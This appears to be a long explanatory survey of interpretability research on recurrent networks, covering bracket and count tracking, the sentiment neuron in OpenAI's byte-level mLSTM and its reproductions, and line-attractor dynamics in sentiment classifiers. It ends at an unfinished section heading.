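Recurrent networks can keep track of an open bracket over a long distance without LSTM cells. In *Training and Analyzing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, Hermans and Schrauwen (2013) trained five-layer networks of ordinary tanh units on Wikipedia, in sequences of 250 characters. In one test passage with 296 characters between two parentheses, the top layer raised the score for a closing parenthesis until the parenthesis closed, then immediately lowered it. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper noted that researchers had thought this was possible only with Hessian-free optimization, a much more elaborate training method.

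Hermans and Schrauwen describe the open parenthesis as a "pseudo-stable attractor-like state", which the network tends to stay in until some input moves it out. The network's failures fit this description. It stopped tracking an open parenthesis after a full stop inside the parentheses, although not after the full stops in abbreviations such as *dr.* It also did not respond to an opening parenthesis at the start of a sentence and could not handle nested parentheses.

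Hermans and Schrauwen also gave each network 2,000 passages ending in an opening parenthesis and let it continue the text. They counted a failure if no closing parenthesis appeared within 500 characters or if a second opening one came first. The five-layer network in which every layer fed the output failed in 12% of cases, and the five-layer network in which only the top layer fed it failed in 16%. A single-layer network with about the same number of weights failed in 28%. These tests measure whole networks and layers, so they don't show whether any single unit tracked the parentheses.

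*LSTMVis*, a visual tool by Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), makes the search for units more systematic. The user marks a stretch of text and sets a threshold, and the tool selects the units whose activation stays above it throughout. It then searches a large text for other passages in which many of the same units are active. If a user marks a quotation and all the matches are also quotations, the selected units are probably related to quotations. If the matches have nothing in common, the user can abandon that explanation.

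Strobelt and colleagues tried the tool on an artificial language of parentheses nested up to four deep, with digits that gave the current depth. In an LSTM with two layers of 300 units, most changes in activity occurred at parentheses. When they marked the beginning of a stretch at depth four, the tool selected several units, and the matches it found were other stretches at that depth. This does not show that the network had learned to count parentheses in general, because the digits repeatedly gave the depth and a finite-state machine can handle a fixed limit of four.

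Strobelt and colleagues found that single units were rarely interpretable in models trained on natural text, with exceptions for quotation marks, brackets and commas. (Researchers later found parenthesis neurons in LSTM translation models too.) Grammar appeared in combinations of units. In a word-level model trained on news text, the sets of active units largely separated noun phrases from verb phrases. Single units were more often meaningful in a model trained on the chords of pop songs, where some turned on at the start of a standard progression and stayed on until it resolved. Single units may therefore be more likely to encode properties with a regular beginning and end, but a few examples from one tool don't establish this.

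### Counting in LSTMs and GRUs

Matching brackets nested to any depth requires a count that can go up and down. The language $a^nb^n$ isolates this problem, and $a^nb^nc^n$ makes it harder because the number of *a*'s must match two later groups. In *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*, Gers and Schmidhuber (2001) report that LSTMs were, to their knowledge, the first recurrent networks to learn $a^nb^nc^n$. Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and Schmidhuber (2002) used a different training method in *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*. Their LSTM was trained only on strings up to $n = 10$ but handled strings up to $n = 1{,}000$ and beyond. The simple recurrent networks of 1995 handled only much shorter strings, even on $a^nb^n$.

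The mechanism works like the line counter, except that it counts down as well as up. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, explain that an LSTM can compare the number of *a*'s and *b*'s by setting both the forget and input gates to 1, adding 1 for each *a*, subtracting 1 for each *b*, and checking whether the result is zero. A second cell can do the same for the *c*'s. Every gate is at one of its limits, which makes the solution relatively easy to find and keep during training.

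A GRU has no equivalent, because one gate controls both how much it keeps and how much it writes:

$$h_t = z_t * h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) * g_t$$

The new value is a weighted average of the old value and a candidate between −1 and 1, so it cannot leave that range. With $z = 0.9$ and a candidate of 1, a unit that starts at 0 goes to 0.10, 0.19 and 0.27. After 50 steps it reaches 0.995, and the next step adds only 0.0005. The unit can still count up to some limit, but this requires precise intermediate gate values, which are harder to learn and maintain.

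Weiss and colleagues trained a ten-unit LSTM and a ten-unit GRU on both languages. They tested accuracy on random strings in which the groups of letters had equal or nearly equal lengths.

| Language | Longest $n$ in training | Network | First reported errors | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | 100 | LSTM | after $n = 256$ | 100% |
| $a^nb^n$ | 100 | GRU | after $n = 38$ | 87.0% |
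| $a^nb^nc^n$ | 50 | LSTM | after $n = 100$ | 98.6% |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | 50 | GRU | at $n = 9$ | 86.9% |

Plots of the LSTM's cell state show particular cells rising and falling with the count, while the GRU's units show no such clear pattern. The LSTM eventually fails because its gates are not quite at their limits. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that rises by 0.99 for each *a* and falls by 0.98 for each *b*. After 100 of each, the cell is at 1 instead of 0, so the network would predict about one more *b*. This error grows in proportion to the length of the string, whereas small mismatches in the simple recurrent networks multiplied at every step.

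Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, prove that GRUs with finite precision are exactly as powerful as finite-state machines. In practice, the difference between GRUs and LSTMs is less absolute, because an LSTM counter stored as a 32-bit floating-point number is also finite, and adding 1 has no effect beyond about 16.8 million. The more important difference is that LSTMs learn good counters much more easily than GRUs do.

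It is less clear that GRUs' weaker counting matters for ordinary text. *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) also found that GRUs count less well than LSTMs, and proposed that counting ability helps explain success at language tasks. But the best GRUs that Karpathy and colleagues trained had slightly lower losses than their best LSTMs on both *War and Peace* and the Linux code. Tracking the length of a 70-character line needs only a bounded counter, which a GRU can learn. Researchers have since studied line breaking and quote closing in transformers, which have no recurrent counter.

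### A unit for word and morpheme boundaries

Unlike quotes, brackets and newlines, the boundary between *according* and *-ly* in *accordingly* has no visible marker in the text. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, found a unit that seems to respond to such boundaries between morphemes, the meaningful parts of words. Their LSTM had one layer of 256 units and was trained on 7 million characters of Wikipedia. They collected the five contexts in which each unit was most active. About 40 units looked meaningful, including one for closing punctuation and one for places where a suffix such as *-ion* was likely to follow.

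The unit that Kementchedjhieva and Lopez call the word unit often peaked at the ends of words, but also after *it* in *its* and after *according* in *accordingly*. They conclude that it more probably signals the end of a familiar sequence of letters than an upcoming space. The correlation between its activity and the probability that the model assigned to a space was only 0.08, and the unit did not peak after a closing parenthesis, where a space is likely.

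A classifier trained on the network's states supports part of this account. It found morpheme boundaries much better where a word could have ended, as in *drink+ing* (F1 score 68.9), than where one could not, as in *dis+like* (27.6). The F1 score combines the share of predicted boundaries that are correct with the share of real boundaries found. The network seems to have learned about morphemes mostly by generalizing from words. But the classifier used all the units, so its results do not show that the word unit carried this information.

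Kementchedjhieva and Lopez did not ablate the unit or report how often it peaked at boundaries across the whole text. They consider themselves lucky to have found it and warn that other character models may not have such a unit, since even a different random initialization can change how a network processes its input.

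## The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a unit that tracks sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative. They had trained the network only to predict the next byte, which in plain English text is the next character. A cell can track quotations or line length by relying on particular characters, but no single character marks a review as favorable.

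Earlier general-purpose sentence vectors, learned from novels, worked less well for classifying reviews than models trained directly on that task. Radford and colleagues suspected that the mismatch between novels and reviews was part of the problem, so they trained their model on 82 million Amazon product reviews, over 38 billion bytes of text. They truncated backpropagation to 256 bytes at a time. One pass through the data took a month on four graphics processors. The final loss was 1.12 bits per byte, or a typical probability of about 0.46 for the correct next byte.

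### The multiplicative LSTM

The network had a single layer of 4,096 units and used a variant of the LSTM that Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling*. In an ordinary LSTM, the weights applied to the previous hidden state are the same for every character. The multiplicative LSTM, or mLSTM, first computes an intermediate vector

$$m_t = (W_{mx} x_t) * (W_{mh} h_{t-1})$$

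and then uses $m_t$ wherever the ordinary LSTM would use $h_{t-1}$. The cell state and hidden state follow the same equations as before.

The first factor gives every character its own list of multipliers. Suppose one coordinate of $W_{mh} h_{t-1}$ is 0.8, and its multiplier is 1.5 for the letter *t* and −1 for a full stop. The gates then receive 1.2 for the *t* and −0.8 for the full stop, although the hidden state is the same. This approximates a network with a separate recurrent matrix for each character, but uses far fewer weights. An ordinary LSTM has four recurrent matrices, one for each gate and one for the candidate, and the mLSTM adds only $W_{mh}$. With 4,096 units, the five matrices contain about 84 million weights.

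Krause and colleagues argued that this flexibility helps a network recover from surprising characters. On a large file of mostly English text and markup, their mLSTM's loss was 0.11 bits per character lower than a two-layer LSTM's, and the gap was twice as large immediately after a surprising character. Radford and colleagues chose the mLSTM, whose design reserves no unit for sentiment, because it learned faster than an ordinary LSTM in their early trials.

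### How a penalized classifier exposed one unit

To classify a text, Radford and colleagues ran it through the trained network and applied tanh to the final cell state, which gave a vector $v$ of 4,096 numbers. They then trained a logistic regression classifier on labeled examples, with an L1 penalty on its weights. With labels $y_i$ of 1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones, training minimizes

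$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot v_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

where $w$ holds one weight per unit, $b$ is an offset and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This classifier reached 91.8% accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews. The previous best was 90.2%, from an ensemble of 30 models trained on 6,920 labeled sentences. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), which announced the work, reports that the classifier matched that ensemble with only 232 labeled sentences. It also reports that the researchers found the unit after noticing that the penalized classifier used surprisingly few of the 4,096 units. On closer inspection, one unit was highly predictive of sentiment by itself.

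Radford and colleagues tested this unit on full-length film reviews from IMDB. Its values at the end of each review formed two distinct peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

The unit's value, plotted character by character, changes sharply after words such as *best* and *horrendous*. It can also change at the end of a phrase. In a sentence that ends *got lost in the film*, the value drops after *lost* and again at the end of the sentence, although *in the film* expresses no opinion. This suggests that the unit does more than respond to individual words, but OpenAI gives only selected examples.

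The small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% shows that the other units add little to the information in the sentiment unit, but they could still duplicate it. The results therefore do not establish Radford and colleagues' conclusion that the unit held almost all the sentiment information the network had retained.

The L1 penalty can hide such duplication. Suppose one unit is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, while another is 0.5 and −0.5 for the same reviews. The two units carry the same information, but to contribute 2 to the score of a positive review, the classifier needs a weight of 2 on the first or 4 on the second. Because the L1 penalty is proportional to the absolute size of the weights, the classifier uses only the first unit. A squared penalty would lead it to use both, with weights of 1.6 and 0.8.

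### The plateau on Yelp reviews

Radford and colleagues also tried the full set of units on 598,000 Yelp reviews. After about ten labeled examples, accuracy rose by only a little over one percentage point as the number of examples grew roughly 10,000-fold. It ended at 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used the 500,000 most common phrases of up to five words.

The paper suggests several reasons. Yelp reviews discuss hospitality, location and atmosphere, which seldom matter in product reviews. The network may also give too much weight to the last few sentences of a long review. Finally, a simple classifier trained on fixed inputs eventually stops benefiting from more labels. The phrase-based classifier was also linear, but it had far more inputs and could learn about restaurants directly from the Yelp data.

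We would expect this early plateau if a few units provide most of the usable signal, since ten examples may be enough to find them and set a threshold. The plateau also shows how much the representation depends on the training text. The same network did poorly at judging how closely related two image captions were, a task with little resemblance to product reviews.

### Removing the unit from the classifier

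Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested for duplication directly. They trained classifiers on all the units in OpenAI's released network, on all except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on the Treebank, IMDB, and two sets of short texts, one from Rotten Tomatoes and one from Amazon.

| Units available to the classifier | Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
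|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment unit alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Donnelly and Roegiest made their own training and test splits, so small differences from the original figures are not meaningful. Removing the unit reduced accuracy by about half a point on IMDB and did not reduce it on the Treebank. The other units must therefore contain nearly all the information about sentiment that the classifier needs.

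The unit alone also did less well on short texts. Its accuracy was 0.8 points below the full set's on IMDB but 3.2 points below on the Treebank, where it made about 39% more errors. The original paper reported the single unit's accuracy only on IMDB, the dataset where it comes closest to the full set.

Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each. Most were more accurate on the Treebank than the sentiment unit alone. A random set of 100 has only about a 2% chance of including the sentiment unit, so that unit cannot explain the result. In another test, they removed units one at a time, starting with those that had the largest classifier weights. Accuracy fell to that of the sentiment unit alone only when about 100 units remained.

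These results are strong evidence that sentiment information is spread widely across the network. They are weaker evidence that the sentiment unit is unremarkable, because a classifier can combine weak signals from 100 units. When Donnelly and Roegiest tested units individually, a few others rivaled the sentiment unit, but many were poor predictors. The representation of sentiment therefore seems to be both local and distributed, with one unusually informative unit and many others that together hold much the same information.

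Donnelly and Roegiest concluded that the unit is not necessary for effective classification, and they linked this to a 2018 argument by Morcos and colleagues that interpretable units need not be important to a network. But they deleted the unit only from the classifier's inputs. The language model was intact when it processed the reviews, so the unit could still influence every other unit at each step through $m_t$, and some of the information in those units may have come from it.

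A more direct test would be to hold the unit at zero while the network reads each review. If the other units depended on it, a classifier trained on them would lose much more than half a point. Researchers could also measure how much worse the network becomes at predicting the next byte, especially in words that express an opinion. Neither paper reports this experiment, and the deletion result does not show whether the language model relies on the unit when it predicts or writes text.

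### The effect of one added word

Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the classifiers were easy to mislead. They added *Wonderful* or *Terrible* to the end of every test review, whatever its label, and compared classifiers that used the final cell state, as in the original work, with classifiers that used the average cell state over the whole text. Both used all 4,096 units.

| Words added at the end | Treebank, final state | Treebank, average | IMDB, final state | IMDB, average |
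|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.76% | 88.03% | 92.28% | 92.82% |
| One positive | 52.17% | 89.13% | 91.16% | 92.87% |
| One negative | 72.16% | 89.02% | 90.69% | 92.91% |
| Ten positive | not tested | not tested | 50.30% | 89.73% |
| Ten negative | not tested | not tested | 53.17% | 92.68% |

A single occurrence of the word *Wonderful* cut accuracy on the Treebank from 91.76% to 52.17%. The Treebank has similar numbers of positive and negative sentences, so a classifier that called every sentence positive would do about as well. Averaging the state over the text almost eliminated the problem but was less accurate on ordinary short reviews.

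This is a serious weakness in a sentiment classifier, but less clearly a fault in the sentiment unit, because the classifiers used all the units and the experiment does not show how much the sentiment unit contributed to the errors. The current sentiment of a text may also be more useful to a language model than its average sentiment. After a reviewer writes *Wonderful*, more praise is a reasonable prediction even if the previous sentence was critical.

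The results for longer texts also suggest that the network responds to more than the last word. IMDB reviews are about ten times as long as the short ones, and adding one word barely changed their classification, while adding ten had a drastic effect. This pattern would make sense if the network accumulated evidence as it read. Researchers have since studied this idea in smaller sentiment classifiers, where they describe the accumulation as movement along a line of stable states. The comparison between short and long reviews is only suggestive because the two datasets had separately trained classifiers.

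### Writing with the unit clamped

Radford and colleagues tested the unit's effect on the language model by clamping its value at 1 or −1 at every step while the network generated reviews one byte at a time. The paper prints five samples for each setting. The positive ones include praise for a hammock and a pair of pants, and the negative ones include complaints about a blank package and a broken product.

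The control was imperfect, since three of the five negative samples also contain clear praise, and one begins *Great little item*. Radford and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. Because of this imbalance, the network would probably write mostly favorable reviews without any intervention, so the negative samples are better evidence than the positive ones that clamping changes the output. Radford and colleagues do not report how often clamping works.

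In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) measured how often generated reviews kept the sentiment of the originals. They gave a 4,096-unit mLSTM 1,000 real reviews from each of two datasets and had it generate 20 new reviews from each one. A separate classifier, about 96% accurate on real reviews, then judged whether each generated review had the same sentiment as the original. In one condition, the researchers clamped the sentiment unit to match the original review.

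On Amazon reviews, clamping the unit raised the share of generated texts with the intended sentiment from 63.2% to 70.7%. On Yelp reviews, the share was 71.0% without clamping and 70.1% with it, a difference within the margin of error.

This was a fairly mild test of the unit's influence. After the network had read a positive review, many of its other units would already have encoded positive sentiment, so clamping the sentiment unit to 1 might have added little. Clamping it to the opposite value would show more clearly whether it could override the other units.

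These experiments show that changing the unit can change what the network writes, but not that the unit is solely responsible for sentiment. Clamping the unit affects the next-byte scores both directly and through other units, which may produce much of the effect. A useful control would be to clamp other units that predict sentiment and compare the effects.

### Reproductions and reversed polarity

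A second network also learned a sentiment unit. A version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* submitted to ICLR 2018 describes this network, which was trained with the same settings as the first except for a change in how its weights were parameterized. Its best single unit scored 92.42% on IMDB, compared with 92.30% in the first network.

Puri, Kirby and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia also repeated the work in *Large Scale Language Modeling* (2018), using 128 graphics processors to train the same kind of network in about four hours. Their 4,096-unit networks generally came within one or two percentage points of the original accuracy on the Treebank and IMDB when the classifier could use all the units. A network with 8,192 units reached 93.8% on the Treebank. The paper does not discuss single units.

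An early version of the documentation for Nvidia's *sentiment discovery* code reports that the best single unit in Nvidia's network classified 86.71% of Treebank sentences correctly. A classifier with access to all the units scored 91.27% and gave nonzero weights to 107 of them. This gap is larger than the one Donnelly and Roegiest found for OpenAI's network on the same dataset, and it supports their view that one unit does not capture everything the network has learned about sentiment.

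According to the documentation, training sometimes produces a unit whose value is high for positive text and sometimes one whose value is high for negative text. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained a new network, and its sentiment unit had the opposite polarity to OpenAI's. They took this as a sign that such units are a product of the architecture, though their form may vary.

The reversal is unsurprising, because the sign of a unit does not affect what an LSTM can compute. If every candidate value of a unit changes sign, its cell state and hidden state change sign too. Reversing the sign of its outgoing weights then restores the original predictions. The unit's position is also arbitrary, since the units can be renumbered without changing what the network computes. The sentiment unit is number 2388 in OpenAI's model and number 1285 in Nvidia's.

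Radford and colleagues suggest that the element-by-element action of an LSTM's gates may encourage features to line up with single units. One possible reason is that each unit has its own gates. Suppose two units both stored a combination of sentiment and the spelling of the current word. Their forget gates would have to stay open to keep the sentiment, but close at the end of the word to clear the spelling. A unit devoted to sentiment avoids this conflict. Radford and colleagues also note that sentiment is probably very useful for predicting the text of a review. They test neither idea directly, and the gates clearly do not prevent other units from carrying information about sentiment.

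### Other data and architectures

Evidence from other kinds of data is mixed. Ferreira and Whitehead (2019), in *Learning to Generate Music With Sentiment*, trained a 4,096-unit mLSTM on piano arrangements of video game music and used an L1-penalized classifier to find units related to sentiment. They had to adjust several units, rather than one, to control the mood of the music. Listeners agreed that the pieces meant to be positive sounded positive, but found the negative ones ambiguous. The study used far less training data than OpenAI's and only 966 labeled musical phrases, so the difference could have come from the music or from the amount of data.

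Single units in other networks can represent properties other than sentiment. A DeepChem forum post about *Unsupervised rational protein engineering with sequence only deep representation learning* describes a network trained on protein sequences in which one unit distinguished alpha helices from beta sheets, two common shapes of protein segment. A student project at the University of Freiburg, *concept neurons*, looked for parts of speech in an LSTM that read text byte by byte. One unit was enough to identify some parts of speech, while others required several.

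The clearest reproductions of the sentiment neuron all used mLSTMs with 4,096 units trained on Amazon reviews. They do not test OpenAI's suggestion that the effect is a general property of certain large networks trained to predict what comes next. Later work on transformers has mostly described sentiment as a direction across many units. Puri and colleagues trained mLSTMs with 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 units on the same reviews, which could have shown how large a network must be before a sentiment unit appears. They compared the networks' prediction losses but did not report whether the smaller ones had such a unit.

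## Line attractors in recurrent sentiment classifiers

A network that accumulates evidence about sentiment has to keep a running total. It can store the total in one unit or across many, and if it uses many, a plot of any single unit may show nothing recognizable. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) therefore studied the whole hidden state in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They found that small sentiment classifiers store the total as a position along a line attractor, a line of states that barely change until new evidence arrives.

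### Searching for fixed points

The networks that learned $a^nb^n$ had only two units, so researchers could study their fixed points fairly directly. For larger networks, Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed a numerical search. If $F$ is the update rule of a network with $N$ units, then $F(h, 0)$ is the state that follows $h$ when the input is zero. The search looks for states that minimize

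$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N} \lVert h - F(h, 0) \rVert^2$$

Maheswaranathan and colleagues used this version for text. The researcher freezes the weights, starts from a state the network visited on real data, and adjusts $h$ step by step to lower $q$. Repeating this from many starting states gives a map of the fixed points, where $q$ is zero, and the slow points, where $q$ is very small.

Running the network until it settles would miss some fixed points. For example, the earlier one-unit network $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ settles near 0.96 when run forward from 0.1. Lowering $q$ from the same starting state leads instead to the unstable fixed point at 0, because $q$ depends only on how far one update moves the state.

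Unstable fixed points can matter to a computation. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three independent yes-or-no values, each of which a brief input pulse could change. A search from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of values. Most of the rest were saddle points, which attract nearby states along almost every direction but repel them along one. When the researchers gradually strengthened a pulse, the network's state passed closer to a saddle point and then switched to the new memory.

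Another network, with 100 units, had to output the average of its last two inputs, so it needed to store two graded values. It had only two true fixed points, but the search also found a sheet of slow points. The state drifted across this sheet too slowly to matter during a trial. Sussillo and Barak argue that slow points are often good enough, since few realistic tasks require unlimited memory.

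*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) applies the method to an image classifier whose fixed point moves at every step. The network's state follows that point about one step behind.

### How long each direction keeps information

Close to a fixed point, a matrix can approximate the update. Each entry of this matrix, the recurrent Jacobian $J^{rec}$, gives the effect of a small change in one unit on the next value of another. As in the $a^nb^n$ networks, each of its eigenvalues $\lambda$ is the factor per step for deviations along one direction, here called a mode. After $t$ steps, a share $\lvert\lambda\rvert^t$ of a deviation remains. Setting this equal to $e^{-t/\tau}$ gives a shrinking mode the time constant

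$$\tau = \frac{1}{\lvert \ln \lvert\lambda\rvert \rvert}$$

which is the number of words after which about 37% of the deviation remains. The table also gives the share that remains after 175 words, roughly the average length of the Yelp reviews in the 2019 study.

| Eigenvalue | Time constant in words | Share left after 175 words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 84% |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.000001% |

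Only a mode with an eigenvalue very close to 1 can carry information from the first sentence of a review to the last. On an ideal line attractor, the eigenvalue is exactly 1 along the line and below 1 in every other direction, so the state keeps its place on the line and quickly returns to the line if pushed off it.

### The line in trained classifiers

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained LSTMs, GRUs, simple recurrent networks and update gate networks, which have a single gate. They trained each kind on Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The networks read a text word by word, then classified it as positive or negative using the readout, a weighted sum of the final hidden state.

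The main example in "Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics" is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three principal components explained about 90% of the variance in its hidden states over 1,000 test reviews. An untrained network's states on the same reviews were spread over many more dimensions, so training had produced the simpler structure. Elman's early cluster analyses did not include a comparison with an untrained network.

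The search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve aligned with the readout weights. Words such as *amazing* moved the state towards one end of the curve, words such as *horrible* moved it towards the other, and neutral words had little effect. With no input, the network came close to a fixed point within a few steps. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. From the figures in the table, those two modes would still retain about 17% of the effect of a review's first word, so the memory is mostly but not strictly one-dimensional.

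No real word has a vector of zeros, but the average word vector was very close to zero, and linearizing around it gave the same results as linearizing around the zero input.

Unlike a probe, this analysis finds a direction that the classifier must use. The prediction is a weighted sum of the final state, and the line points roughly the same way as the weights, so moving the final state along the line changes the prediction. It is less certain that counting along the line explains everything the network does. A bag-of-words classifier, which adds up one learned weight per word and ignores word order, did nearly as well on Yelp and better on IMDB:

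| Classifier | Yelp | IMDB | Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Simple recurrent | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| Update gate | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

Counting positive and negative words could therefore explain most of the networks' accuracy, but not the gated networks' advantage on Yelp.

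After one step, the linear approximation also had an error of around 10% of the size of the hidden state, which may be large compared with the effect of a single word. The errors built up over a review, and replacing the LSTM with its linear approximations made classification much less accurate. However, a linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the task itself seems to need little beyond linear counting.

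Nearly all the networks had the same kind of line, although the simple recurrent network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may be universal across these architectures. The networks may share it because ordinary training favors it, rather than because the task requires it. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to add up one of two noisy inputs. All 40 ordinary networks used line attractors, even though their random seeds and initial weight scales varied. When the researchers penalized a new network for having states like those of an ordinary one, it learned the task with oscillating states and no line of slow points. Their tasks came from neuroscience, so it remains open whether a text classifier could also learn its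 task without such a line.

### What a word writes and where the network keeps it

Each mode has two directions associated with it. The left eigenvector $\ell$ determines how much of a word's immediate effect enters the mode, and the right eigenvector $r$ is the direction in which the network then keeps it. If $J^{inp}x$ is the immediate effect of word $x$ on the hidden state, its effect $k$ steps later is approximately

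$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k \, r_a \, (\ell_a^\top J^{inp} x)$$

with one term for each mode $a$. The part in brackets is a single number, the amount written.

A two-unit example shows why the left and right eigenvectors can point in different directions. Suppose that at each step unit $u$ keeps its value, while unit $v$ becomes two thirds of $u$ plus half of its own old value. A word that adds 0.3 to $u$ produces the states (0.3, 0), (0.3, 0.2), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.35), which approach (0.3, 0.4). If the word adds 0.3 to $v$ instead, the states are (0, 0.3), (0, 0.15) and (0, 0.075), which quickly approach zero. The left eigenvector of the lasting mode points along (1, 0) because only changes to $u$ have a lasting effect. The right eigenvector is (0.6, 0.8) because that effect is present in both units.

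A researcher who plotted these units would probably pick $v$ as the sentiment unit, since its settled value varies more. But setting $u$ to zero would destroy the memory, whereas if $v$ were set to zero, $u$ would restore it within a few steps.

In the trained LSTM, neutral words barely changed the slowest mode, while positive and negative words changed it in opposite directions. This held at fixed points all along the line. This mode's right eigenvector pointed along the line, so each positive or negative word shifted the state from one fixed point towards another.

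### Negation and emphasis

A classifier that adds a fixed amount to its sentiment score for each word cannot handle *not bad*. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, studied this problem mainly in a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Shuffling the words of the test reviews lowered the GRU's accuracy by about four percentage points, to roughly the level of a bag-of-words classifier, so the network was using word order.

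They first trained networks on an artificial language in which *extremely* doubled the value of the next word and *not* reversed the values of the next four. Words with a value of their own moved the state along the line, while *extremely* and *not* pushed it off the line. This changed the effect of the words that followed, so *good* after *not* moved the state in the negative direction. The state stayed off the line for one word after *extremely* and four after *not*, matching the rules of the language.

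Maheswaranathan and Sussillo looked for such modifiers in the Yelp network by measuring how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the network's response to what came next. *Not*, *never*, *very* and *definitely* scored highly, as did less obvious words such as *poisoning*. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance in how these words displaced the network's state. The displacements faded with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words, so about a tenth of the slower-fading displacement would remain after ten words.

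Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then removed the modifier directions from the hidden state at every step. The network stopped responding to negation and emphasis but still added up positive and negative words, and its accuracy fell to about its level on shuffled reviews. Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. The experiment ablates a subspace rather than a unit, and the random-direction control makes it unusually good evidence that the network needs these particular directions to handle negation and emphasis.

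The network also gave extra weight to the beginnings and ends of reviews. Its learned starting state lay off the line and acted much like an intensifier. A word's effect on the prediction was largest at first and took about 50 words to settle, so a review ended before the effect of its last words could fade. Something similar may help explain why adding *Wonderful* to the end of a short review so often misled classifiers built on OpenAI's network. The extra weight on final words helped the Yelp network little, since adding 50 blank tokens to each review lowered test accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

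As a final check, the researchers added these effects to a bag-of-words model, using modifiers whose influence faded over time and extra weight for the first and last words. The model's accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, recovering about 90% of what the GRU, at 95.84%, had gained from word order.

### More than two classes

A classifier has to store more information when there are more classes. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) repeated the fixed-point search on several tasks with more classes and found that the shape of the slow region depended on the labels.

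| Task | Shape of the slow region | What a position records |
|---|---|---|
| Three news topics | Triangle | Relative evidence for each topic |
| Four news topics | Tetrahedron | Relative evidence for each topic |
| Ratings from one to five stars | Plane | Roughly, sentiment and intensity |
| Two independent emotion labels | Square | Evidence for each label separately |

Three topics need two dimensions because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as scores of 5, 3 and 2, so the network can discard the overall level. In general, $N$ mutually exclusive topics need $N-1$ dimensions, and this held for artificial data with up to ten classes. When labels are independent, the overall level matters and the network has to keep $N$ numbers.

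The plane for star ratings is more surprising, since the five ratings might be expected to lie on a single line from bad to good. But *horrible* did not have the same effect as several uses of *poor*, and *okay* counted as evidence for a middling rating. An artificial dataset that gave words only a sentiment value did not reproduce the behavior of networks trained on real reviews, but one that also gave them an intensity value matched it well.

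Aitken and colleagues could predict the number of dimensions from a table of how often each word appeared in each class, without looking at the network. The geometry therefore seems to come largely from the training data. It also depends on training choices, because a strong penalty on the size of the weights reduced the number of dimensions and a weak one could increase it.

The rule does not hold for every text classifier. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, trained small networks to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven types, such as playing music or asking about the weather. The rule predicts six dimensions, but many networks needed fewer. The search also found a few separate fixed points rather than a continuous region. One GRU with 16 units had three stable points and four saddle points.

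The network had only three stable points, too few for each of the seven request types to have its own. The final states still formed seven compact clusters, each aligned with the readout weights for its type. Requests are short, so the network may produce its output while the state is still moving, in which case it would not need a stable point for every type.

The same researchers trained a GRU on airline queries, almost 74% of which were about flights. Its overall accuracy was 93.7%, but it never correctly identified a query about meals, a type with only six training examples. Most of the rare types shared one crowded region of the state space. Questions about flight numbers formed a fairly distinct cluster there, but the readout weights for that type pointed in a different direction, so the network missed six of the eight test examples.

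### One unit or one line

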